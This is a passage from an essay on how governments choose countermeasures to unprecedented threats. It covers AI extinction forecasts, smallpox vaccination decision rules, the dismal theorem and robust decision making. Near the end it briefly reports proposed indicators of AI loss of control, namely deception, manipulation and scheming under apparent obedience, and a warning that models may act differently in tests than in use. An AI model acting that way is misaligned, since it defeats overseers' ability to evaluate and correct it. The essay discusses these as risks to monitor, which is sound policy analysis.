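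The comparison between the two scenarios doesn't show which countermeasures a government should choose, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague. One expert may have imagined stricter security at AI companies, and another an international treaty. The fall from 21% to 12% therefore shows only that the experts think something would help.

### How good the forecasters have been

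Forecasts of extinction can't be checked in time to be useful, but the tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

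Experts and superforecasters both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The median expert expected 0.6 million tonnes and superforecasters expected about half that, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither was more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everybody's forecasts, though, was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

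More recent forecasts of AI have often been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. According to Todd, it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

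Todd chose which forecasts to review, and some that others have scored look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for a cybersecurity test were 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. The clearest error is therefore about what AI can do. That doesn't necessarily mean people have underestimated the danger, because an AI catastrophe also depends on how people use the systems and whether they can control them.

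So far, a good record on short-range questions doesn't show whom to trust about extinction. In the tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned of such a problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began, because feedback on existential risk is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

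AI doesn't yet remove this obstacle. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions and cost far less than a team of superforecasters. Researchers don't yet know how quickly that advantage fades on unusual questions. These include conditional forecasts, which governments need in order to estimate how one event would change the chance of another.

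### Keeping ignorance visible

The 25% in Lohn's example could come from someone who has studied AI risk exhaustively, or from someone who knows almost nothing and is slightly optimistic. Lohn proposes two further measures to distinguish these cases. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an event, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For rolling a star on the half-seen die described earlier, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 represents the three hidden faces.

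Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief equals C, and Plausibility equals C + I. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3, as before. The same formula shows how differently people could arrive at the estimates of extinction from AI:

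| Judgement | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 25%, with almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |
| A possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| A possible concerned forecaster | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

The first two experts would give a minister the same probability, but the second would have good reason to ask for research first. The last two have the same Belief, although their probabilities differ 250-fold. They would agree on how strong the case for extinction is and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn made up these numbers to show what is possible. Nobody asked the real groups for theirs, and the reasons those groups gave suggest that their Beliefs differed as well as their probabilities.

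The method has hidden assumptions, including how to divide ignorance between the two outcomes. Lohn's formula divides it in proportion to the known evidence. Another convention divides it equally, which would turn the second judgement in the table into a probability of 49.9%. With so little evidence, the probability depends almost entirely on which convention is used.

The same thing happens when analysts combine several experts' judgements. Lohn gives the example of one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If the rest of each judgement is ignorance, and the two are independent, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%. If instead the first is 85% sure there will be no catastrophe and the second is 80% sure, their combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules for conflicting evidence the analyst uses. If the experts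 have read the same articles, they aren't independent, and neither rule is suitable.

Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange results, and that Belief is as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as probability is. The more practical part of the proposal, which involves no arithmetic, is that officials who ask how likely a catastrophe is should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. The answers would have been useful in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, where even the treatment of uncertainty was disputed. The committee advised DHS to collect a single probability for each event instead of a range, because the average result would be the same. DHS wanted to keep the ranges, rightly I think, so that its readers wouldn't mistake a shaky ranking for a firm one.

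### An asteroid with calculable odds

Scientists can sometimes use physics to calculate the odds of an event that has never happened. In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to devastate a city. Early observations did not rule out an impact with Earth in December 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact rose to about 3% in mid-February 2025, then fell to a few thousandths of 1% about a week later.

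The estimated chance of an asteroid impact normally rises before it falls. Early observations allow a range of orbits, which cross Earth's path at different places. Suppose these places are spread evenly along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and Earth takes up 13,000 kilometres of it. The chance of an impact is 1%. If more observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. If the next observations shorten it to 100,000 kilometres and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to about zero. Astronomers could say in advance which measurements would settle whether the asteroid will hit, and anyone with the data could repeat the calculation.

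Astronomers can estimate the risk from undiscovered asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Scientists have also used data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give both examples in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and argue that nothing comparable exists for AI.

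### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can put a probability on a unique event, but they object to governments using the existing estimates for extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify an estimate by pointing to similar past events, but none are similar enough to extinction from AI. A forecaster can also derive an estimate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do, but no such theory covers future technology and the politics around it. That leaves personal judgement, which varied enormously in the 2022 tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

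One argument is that a forecaster's track record couldn't reveal a large bias about rare events. If one forecaster knew the true probability of everything and another was identical but never went below 1%, the second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet an evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

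Narayanan and Kapoor base their conclusion partly on legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could accept, and that even an expert's guess doesn't qualify. They would rule out restrictions on AI development and favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

The best reply came from a reader who commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. A policy should therefore also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this, and put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable view about liberty, but it isn't evidence about the risk from AI. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, with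 no reference class or track record to support it.

A government that declines to pay for a safeguard is acting as if the risk were too low to justify the price, even if it refuses to put a number on that risk. Sarma and colleagues add that defence planners look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans, and prepare for those without waiting for agreement on how probable they are.

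Forecasting results since 2024 have weakened one part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if anyone deserved trust on AI risk, it was the superforecasters rather than the AI experts, because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse. However, the AI experts did better on the tournament's AI questions. The essay's main argument still holds, because predicting a mathematics score is very different from predicting extinction. But the poor forecasts of AI progress are a reason not to be reassured by the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate.

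The odds of an asteroid impact assume that nobody tries to deflect it, which gives planners a clear baseline for judging a countermeasure. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable to satisfy customers who want products that do as they are told. It is therefore unclear what "no countermeasures" would mean. Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may have assumed quite different amounts of safety work. Better forecasters wouldn't solve this problem. Before comparing the two estimates, an official would have to ask each expert what they expect companies and governments to do.

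## How different decision rules lead to different countermeasures

Governments need a decision rule, meaning a way to choose between countermeasures given what they know, even when they have a reliable probability for a threat. For many unprecedented threats, officials have no probability they trust. Smallpox vaccination is useful for comparing decision rules because the vaccine itself kills a few people. By 2002 the United States was buying enough vaccine for everyone, so officials could consider vaccinating the public before any attack. Banks and Anderson, in *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, estimated that about 12 in every million people vaccinated have a severe reaction and that a third of those die. At that rate, vaccinating 100 million people would kill about 400, even if no attack ever came.

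### The RAND smallpox model

In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, Bozzette, Boer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2003) used a model to compare these deaths with the deaths that vaccination would prevent. They estimated how the disease spreads using data from outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War. They then simulated five scenarios, ranging from a laboratory release to a large attack on airports, under different policies.

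Under all the policies, health workers respond to an attack by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. The policies differ in who receives the vaccine beforehand. Health workers are the obvious first group, because they would catch the disease disproportionately often. The model gives these death tolls, which include deaths from the vaccine:

| Scenario | No prior vaccination | Health workers only | Health workers and public |
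|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 25 | 482 |
| Laboratory release | 7 | 28 | 484 |
| Human carriers | 19 | 37 | 484 |
| Building attack | 300 | 213 | 535 |
| Low-impact airport attack | 2,735 | 2,218 | 1,123 |
| High-impact airport attack | 54,729 | 43,901 | 13,342 |

No policy is best in every scenario. Vaccinating the public would save more than 41,000 lives in the worst attack but would kill more people than it saved in the four mildest.

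### The break-even probability

If officials can estimate the chance of an attack, they can choose the policy with the fewest expected deaths. Let L be the number of lives that prior vaccination costs if no attack comes, S the net number it saves if one does, and P the probability of the attack. Vaccination then saves P × S lives on average and costs (1 − P) × L. It is worthwhile if the first is larger, which happens when

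P > L / (L + S)

Take health workers and the high-impact airport attack. Vaccinating them costs 25 lives if there is no attack and saves 54,729 − 43,901 = 10,828 if there is one, so the break-even probability is 25/10,853, or 0.23%. Extending vaccination to the public costs another 457 lives without an attack and saves another 30,559 with one. That is worthwhile above 1.5%. Each policy is therefore best for some range of probabilities, as the expected deaths show:

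| Chance of a high-impact attack | No prior vaccination | Health workers only | Health workers and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **55** | 69 | 495 |
| 0.5% | 274 | **244** | 546 |
| 5% | 2,736 | 2,219 | **1,125** |

British intelligence analysts would describe all three probabilities as a "remote chance". A minister who heard only that phrase could not tell whether to vaccinate nobody or everybody.

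The thresholds are much higher for smaller attacks. Vaccinating health workers makes sense if the probability of the low-impact airport attack is above 4.6%, or if the probability of the building attack is above 22%. Vaccinating the public against the building attack never makes sense, because even if the attack were certain, it would lead to 535 deaths instead of 300.

P must also cover the period for which a vaccination protects people. Banks and Anderson report that a smallpox vaccination loses effectiveness after about seven years, although some resistance lasts for decades. If the period is seven years, a threshold of 1.5% corresponds to a yearly chance of about 0.2%. An official who compared a yearly estimate with 1.5% would wait too long to vaccinate.

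The formula also counts every death equally, whoever causes it. Many people would think it worse for a government to kill a healthy nurse with a vaccine than to fail to save a stranger from terrorists. Someone who counted each vaccine death as two would need the probability of an attack to be roughly twice as high before vaccinating.

### Choosing without a probability

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. Across all the listed scenarios, the worst outcome is 54,729 deaths if no one is vaccinated beforehand, 43,901 if health workers are, and 13,342 if the public is too. An official who follows maximin would therefore vaccinate everyone.

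Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for the scenario that occurs. In the building attack, the best policy leads to 213 deaths and no prior vaccination leads to 300, so the regret of no prior vaccination is 87 deaths. The official finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy with the smallest one. This rule also leads to vaccinating everyone, a policy whose largest regret is 482 deaths, when no attack comes.

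But suppose that the officials who wrote the scenarios had thought the airport attacks too far-fetched and left them out. The next table repeats both calculations for shorter lists, giving the figures for no prior vaccination, health workers only, and health workers and public, in that order:

| Worst attack on the list | Worst death toll | Largest regret | Choice under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
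| Human carriers | 19 / 37 / 484 | 0 / 25 / 482 | nobody |
| Building | 300 / 213 / 535 | 87 / 25 / 482 | health workers |
| Low-impact airport | 2,735 / 2,218 / 1,123 | 1,612 / 1,095 / 482 | everyone |
| High-impact airport | 54,729 / 43,901 / 13,342 | 41,387 / 30,559 / 482 | everyone |

The list of scenarios makes the decision. The vaccine and the virus are the same in every row, and an official can move from vaccinating nobody to vaccinating the whole country by adding one attack. Neither rule avoids judgements about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which attacks are plausible enough to include. After that, a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with a chance of one in ten. (Robust decision making, which looks for options that do acceptably across many possible futures, is partly a response to this problem.)

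Treating every scenario as equally likely doesn't help either. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) calls this approach essentially arbitrary, because a lack of information about probabilities is no reason to think they are equal. Five of the six rows in the RAND table are attacks, so equal weighting gives an attack of some kind a probability of 83%. The result also depends on which scenarios are listed, as with GO-Science's AI scenarios. Vaccinating everyone has the lowest average death toll across all six rows, but vaccinating only health workers has the lowest if the two airport attacks are left out.

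Maximin and minimax regret agree throughout the RAND example, but adding one scenario can make them disagree. In this hypothetical scenario, an engineered strain resists the vaccine and kills 100,000 people whatever the government does. Including deaths from the vaccine itself, the total would be 100,000 without prior vaccination, 100,025 with vaccinated health workers and 100,482 with a vaccinated public. Maximin now favours vaccinating nobody because that policy has 25 fewer deaths in its worst case than the next best, even though vaccination could save 41,387 people in the high-impact airport attack. Minimax regret still favours vaccinating everyone. Maximin is therefore a poor rule when no available countermeasure can change the worst case.

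### A second smallpox analysis

Banks and Anderson applied two rules to a similar choice, in a paper that the National Research Council reprinted with its review of the American bioterrorism assessment. They compared four defences, each adding to the one before: stockpiling vaccine, monitoring hospital records for early signs of an attack, vaccinating about 500,000 key workers, and vaccinating most of the public. The attackers could do nothing, strike one small area or strike several cities.

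Nobody knew what each combination would cost, so Banks and Anderson asked experts for ranges and drew random values from them. They repeated this 100 times and counted how often each defence was best. Their minimax rule chooses the defence whose largest possible cost is smallest, which is maximin applied to costs. Their other rule, minimum expected loss, also needs probabilities of attack, so they tried three sets. If the government only stockpiled vaccine, the chance of an attack over about five years was 2% in the optimistic set, 5% in the baseline and 30% in the pessimistic one.

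| Rule | Stockpile | Monitoring | Key workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9 | 24 | 26 | 41 |
| Expected loss, optimistic | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss, baseline | 96 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected loss, pessimistic | 15 | 29 | 40 | 16 |

The minimax rule most often favoured vaccinating everyone, while the expected-loss rule strongly favoured the stockpile unless an attack was quite likely. The chance of an attack also depends on the defence chosen. In the baseline, vaccinating everyone cuts it from 5% to 1%. Including this effect partly addresses the committee's complaint that the official assessment ignored how attackers adapt.

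The numbers are only illustrative, as Banks and Anderson stress. They also give two different values for a human life, $750,000 in one part of the paper and $2.86 million in another, and a higher value would favour defences that save more lives. They suggest that the close result under minimax may be fortunate, since it makes any of the four decisions about equally defensible and leaves managers free to use their own judgement. But officials usually turn to a decision rule because their judgement has not settled the matter. (The government chose a stockpile, monitoring and the vaccination of a limited number of emergency workers.)

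### The case for maximin

Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, where they know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921.

Officials don't always need maximin in such cases. If a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. A range of probabilities can be enough too. If experts agreed only that the chance of a high-impact smallpox attack was between 2% and 20%, vaccinating everyone would be the better choice under the RAND model, because the whole range is above the threshold. A range of 0.1% to 5% would not settle the question, because the threshold falls within it.

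For the harder cases, Sunstein turns to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin was reasonable when the person choosing can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, illustrates this with a choice between an option that gives you either $100 or a bullet and one that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

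Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. This is sensible, but it makes the rule depend on likelihood again, since a threat is unrealistic mainly because it is very unlikely. The RAND example shows how much can depend on the judgement of likelihood. Rawls's second condition may not hold in that example either, because vaccinating everyone causes 482 deaths if no attack comes, and few ministers would regard avoiding those deaths as a gain they could do without.

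Sunstein's earlier essay *Maximin* (2020) argued that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators because it tends to reduce well-being, but described four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify eliminating it, so maximin's only advantage is speed. The rule matters more in the other two, where officials can't assign probabilities or where very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

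### Precaution has its own worst cases

The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for proof of harm. Its strongest form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this version leads "in no direction at all" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk and would therefore be forbidden.

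A cautious official might vaccinate everyone against smallpox in case of an attack, or refuse to in case the vaccine proves more dangerous than expected. Banks and Anderson took their rates of complications from a survey of vaccinations in 1968, when far fewer people were living with weakened immune systems. If the vaccine killed ten times as many people as RAND estimated, and the low-impact airport attack were the worst on the list, the worst outcome would be 5,461 deaths with everyone vaccinated, 2,443 with only health workers vaccinated and 2,735 with nobody vaccinated. An official using maximin would then vaccinate only health workers, reversing the earlier decision to vaccinate the public, because the comparison now includes the vaccine's own worst case.

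In a 2024 essay, Sunstein argues that eliminating a worst case may impose high costs and risks, remove the chance of very large benefits, or create new risks whose probabilities are also unknown. He calls very large but unlikely benefits "miracles" and suggests they may be a mirror image of worst cases. An official who takes an unlikely disaster seriously needs a reason to dismiss an equally unlikely benefit, such as a cure for cancer.

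*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes a compromise in which officials take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, α, is higher for more pessimistic officials, and maximin is the special case in which α is 1. For the full RAND list, the method favours vaccinating everyone whenever α is above 1.5%. This is the same threshold as before because the best case is no attack and the worst is the high-impact attack, so α enters the calculation exactly as a probability would. Farber presents α as a balance of hopes and fears, but in practice officials who refuse to estimate a probability could be choosing one when they set α.

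The US government's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis told agencies to present several plausible scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities. Farber also criticises this guidance for giving agencies little help in writing the scenarios or using the results.

### The dismal theorem

Even when officials use probabilities, one extreme possibility may dominate the calculation. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that, under certain assumptions, expected losses from a catastrophe have no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

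An extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Under a standard formula with a plausible degree of risk aversion, its value is proportional to 1/c², where c is the person's consumption relative to today's. The extra pound is therefore worth four times as much if consumption halves and 10,000 times as much if it falls by 99%. Its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

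Suppose a disaster of size x cuts consumption to e⁻ˣ of today's level. The extra pound is then worth e²ˣ. To find its expected value, economists multiply its value in each disaster by that disaster's probability and add up the results. If disaster sizes follow a bell curve whose spread is known, the probability shrinks roughly as fast as e^(−x²/2). That is faster than e²ˣ grows, so very large disasters add almost nothing to the expected value.

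But scientists have to estimate the spread from a limited record, and it could be much larger than they think. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve with "fat tails", in which extreme disasters are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. Their probability shrinks only like x⁻ᵐ, where m rises with the amount of evidence. However large m is, e²ˣ eventually grows faster than x⁻ᵐ shrinks, so the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this result means people should give up almost everything they have today to protect themselves against the future.

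Weitzman did not take infinity literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, which amounts to putting a finite price on the end of civilisation. He expressed this price as a number, λ, which states how many times their current consumption people would value avoiding the catastrophe. For an individual's death, studies suggest a value of about 100. For civilisation it would presumably be higher, perhaps 1,000. If the catastrophe has probability q, people should be willing to give up this share of their consumption to prevent it:

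qλ / (1 + qλ)

With q at 0.5%, the share of consumption that society should give up is 83% if λ is 1,000 and 33% if λ is 100. Nobody has a good way to choose between these values of λ. Weitzman's main point was that removing the infinity does not remove this problem. He concluded that economists shouldn't trust a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the extremes, not that they should abandon the method.

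### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepted the theorem's mathematics but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that it holds only under limited conditions. He questioned both of its main assumptions in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Weitzman assumes that the harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines a killer asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumption, we should pay even if the chance of an impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like that, and it is hard to see why one should.

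The second assumption is that the tails are fat enough. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were surprisingly common, but falls became rarer with size quickly enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people were at least twice as risk-averse as Weitzman assumed. He also used ice cores covering 400,000 years to argue that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C.

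The evidence from past slumps is less reassuring for unprecedented threats. Nordhaus's list consists of wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, which struck countries while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid. Because the record includes no global collapse, it can't show how likely one is. For AI, there is also no long-term record comparable to an ice core.

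Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem leaves out policies. It may show that the expected loss from asteroids is enormous, but if no available policy could stop the largest ones, they should not affect what we do. Officials need to know how much a countermeasure would reduce the loss, and that reduction can be small and finite even if the loss itself is not. Similarly, an attack with the imaginary vaccine-resistant strain of smallpox would be the worst on the list, but it gives no reason to buy more of the existing vaccine.

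He also offers a practical test. Suppose a building code forbids houses within 100 metres of a fault line, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. Planners can repeat the analysis with the worst earthquake expected in 1,000 years, then 10,000. If the safe distance levels off, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the most extreme earthquakes dominate the analysis and no distance is best.

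In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that Nordhaus's own climate models use the kind of formula he was criticising. If that formula gives unreasonable results at the extremes, the models' advice also depends on an arbitrary choice. The reply is fair, but it casts doubt on both sides' numbers. By 2011 the two men's views were closer than the dispute suggests. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that extreme events need careful analysis and that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

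The theorem is least useful for choosing between threats. Weitzman thought it might apply to about half a dozen threats besides climate change, including pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems". If each has an infinite expected loss, a government has no basis for spending more on one than on another. The finite version has the same problem, because nobody can spend 83% of their income on each of six threats. Weitzman ranked climate change above the others, but admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

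### Decision rules for AI

Legal scholars have applied maximin to AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions. He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He argues that when a technology's costs and benefits are uncertain and regulation would reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe, governments should regulate instead of waiting for better estimates. He considered California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models.

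Tokson is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing, but his argument for maximin relies on a probability. He cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. If that figure is roughly right, officials don't need maximin, because an ordinary calculation of expected deaths would justify very expensive precautions. If it is too unreliable to use, it can't show that the risk is substantial. Other experts have given much lower estimates, such as the median of 3% among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

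Tokson also suggests estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its components: that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that this leads to extinction. He finds partial precedents for each, including AI systems that already outperform people at particular tasks and the many species that humans have wiped out. These precedents make the scenario more plausible, but multiplying the probabilities of uncertain steps still has the problems it had in the bioterrorism assessment.

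Maximin is harder to justify for AI than for Gardiner's bullet, because the possible gains are much larger than $50. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it blocks are likely to outweigh the harms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule slowing AI development would prevent a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, but would also delay new medicines. If 1 million people would die because of the delay, then by the break-even formula the rule is worthwhile when the chance of the catastrophe is above about 0.1%. If 100 million would die, the threshold is 11%. People who agree about AI's dangers may therefore still disagree about restricting it, because they expect different benefits.

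Sunstein leaves the question open and describes his 2024 essay as partly a request for help from decision theorists. He thinks maximin becomes doubtful when precautions could eliminate miracles or create uncertain risks of their own. Restricting AI could do both, for instance by depriving a country of a defence against engineered pandemics that only advanced AI could provide. A modest safety test would give up much less than a ban, so the case for it depends far less on which decision rule officials use.

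Maximin also favours a precaution only if it improves the worst case. If the UK banned the training of very large models, a system built in the United States or China could still escape its developer's control. The UK's worst outcome would be the same with or without the ban, so maximin would give no reason to adopt it. An enforceable international agreement could improve that outcome, as could the ability to keep hospitals and power stations running during an attack by a rogue system, if the attack was survivable.

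## How planners choose capabilities instead of predicting events

Every decision rule in the smallpox example needed a list of possible attacks, and adding one attack could reverse the choice. Some planners therefore ask what a government must be able to do in a crisis. They call each of these abilities a capability, and test it against many different crises instead of trying to predict the next one. Contact tracing is one capability, and the power to order a data centre to shut down is another. Tracing helps against smallpox, SARS and Covid-19, so a health minister can decide to build a tracing system without knowing which disease will come next.

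### Running the analysis backwards

The best-known version of this approach is robust decision making, the search for plans that do acceptably in many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how the RAND Corporation uses it. An ordinary analysis predicts the future and then finds the best plan for it. Robust decision making begins with a plan and searches for the futures in which it fails:

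1. Officials and the people affected agree on their goals, the plans to consider and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and record how each plan performs.
3. They look for the conditions that distinguish the failures from the successes.
4. Officials compare ways to fix the weakness. They either choose a plan or go back to the first step with a better one.

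RAND applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan called for 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, but did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

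Only three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, and only when they occurred together. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to reduce imported water more than expected. If any one of these doesn't happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

RAND then replaced the plan's fixed 25-year schedule with a review every five years, in which the agency would compare projected supply with demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset limit. The number of failures fell to about 30, even though the first steps were the same. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25. Further measures would have eliminated almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

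These results come from a model, so they show that the new plan copes with more simulated futures, not whether the region has had fewer shortages since. The model was also fairly good compared with models of other unprecedented threats, because hydrologists understand how rain becomes groundwater.

The second example in the RAND summary is closer to an unprecedented threat. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether the guarantee would cost or save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most. One was the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 11 September 2001. The other was how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed it would pay them nothing, and concluded that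 the guarantee would be expensive. Under almost any other assumption about these payments, the guarantee saved money.

Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are judging their own organisation's work. Most usefully, the analysis showed that the officials' conclusion depended on an assumption about politicians, which nobody had considered the main uncertainty.

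### Plans that change on a signal

The five-yearly check in California is a simple case of an adaptive pathway, a plan that sets in advance which signs planners will watch for and how they will respond. The signs must appear early enough for the next measure to be ready in time. Suppose a dike is safe until the sea has risen by 60 cm, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. Work must begin when the rise reaches 40 cm if the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, or 20 cm if it is rising by 2 cm a year.

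The Netherlands plans its flood defences and water supply in this way. The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* gives the example of strengthening the coast with sand. Engineers can add more or less sand, or put it somewhere else, as they learn how fast the sea is rising. They can also give rivers more room step by step. But some defences can't be built up gradually. The Delta Programme points out that the Delta Works, the country's system of dams and storm barriers, took decades to complete.

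Someone also has to watch for the signs. PBL (2016), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, advised the programme to monitor its own progress and outside changes in science and society. Bloemen, Hammer and colleagues (2019), in *DMDU into Practice*, draw lessons from the Dutch experience but note that there are still no general rules for organising such planning.

Good signs are harder to find for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including deception, manipulation of people and scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to obey. Scheming is harder to measure than sea level because the AI system would be hiding its goals. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that models may behave differently in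 tests than in use.

AI may also develop too fast for a trigger to help. If a government needs two years to pass a law allowing it to shut down a data centre, and a crisis follows six months after the first clear sign, the government has to pass the law before it sees any sign. Adaptive plans therefore work best for threats that develop more slowly than the countermeasures.

### The American list and its 15 scenarios

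The United States has used scenarios to choose capabilities for the whole country. In the mid-2000s the federal government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, worked out what responders would need to do in each, and combined the results in the Target Capabilities List of 2007. The list gave cities, states and federal agencies a shared description of what they should be able to do.

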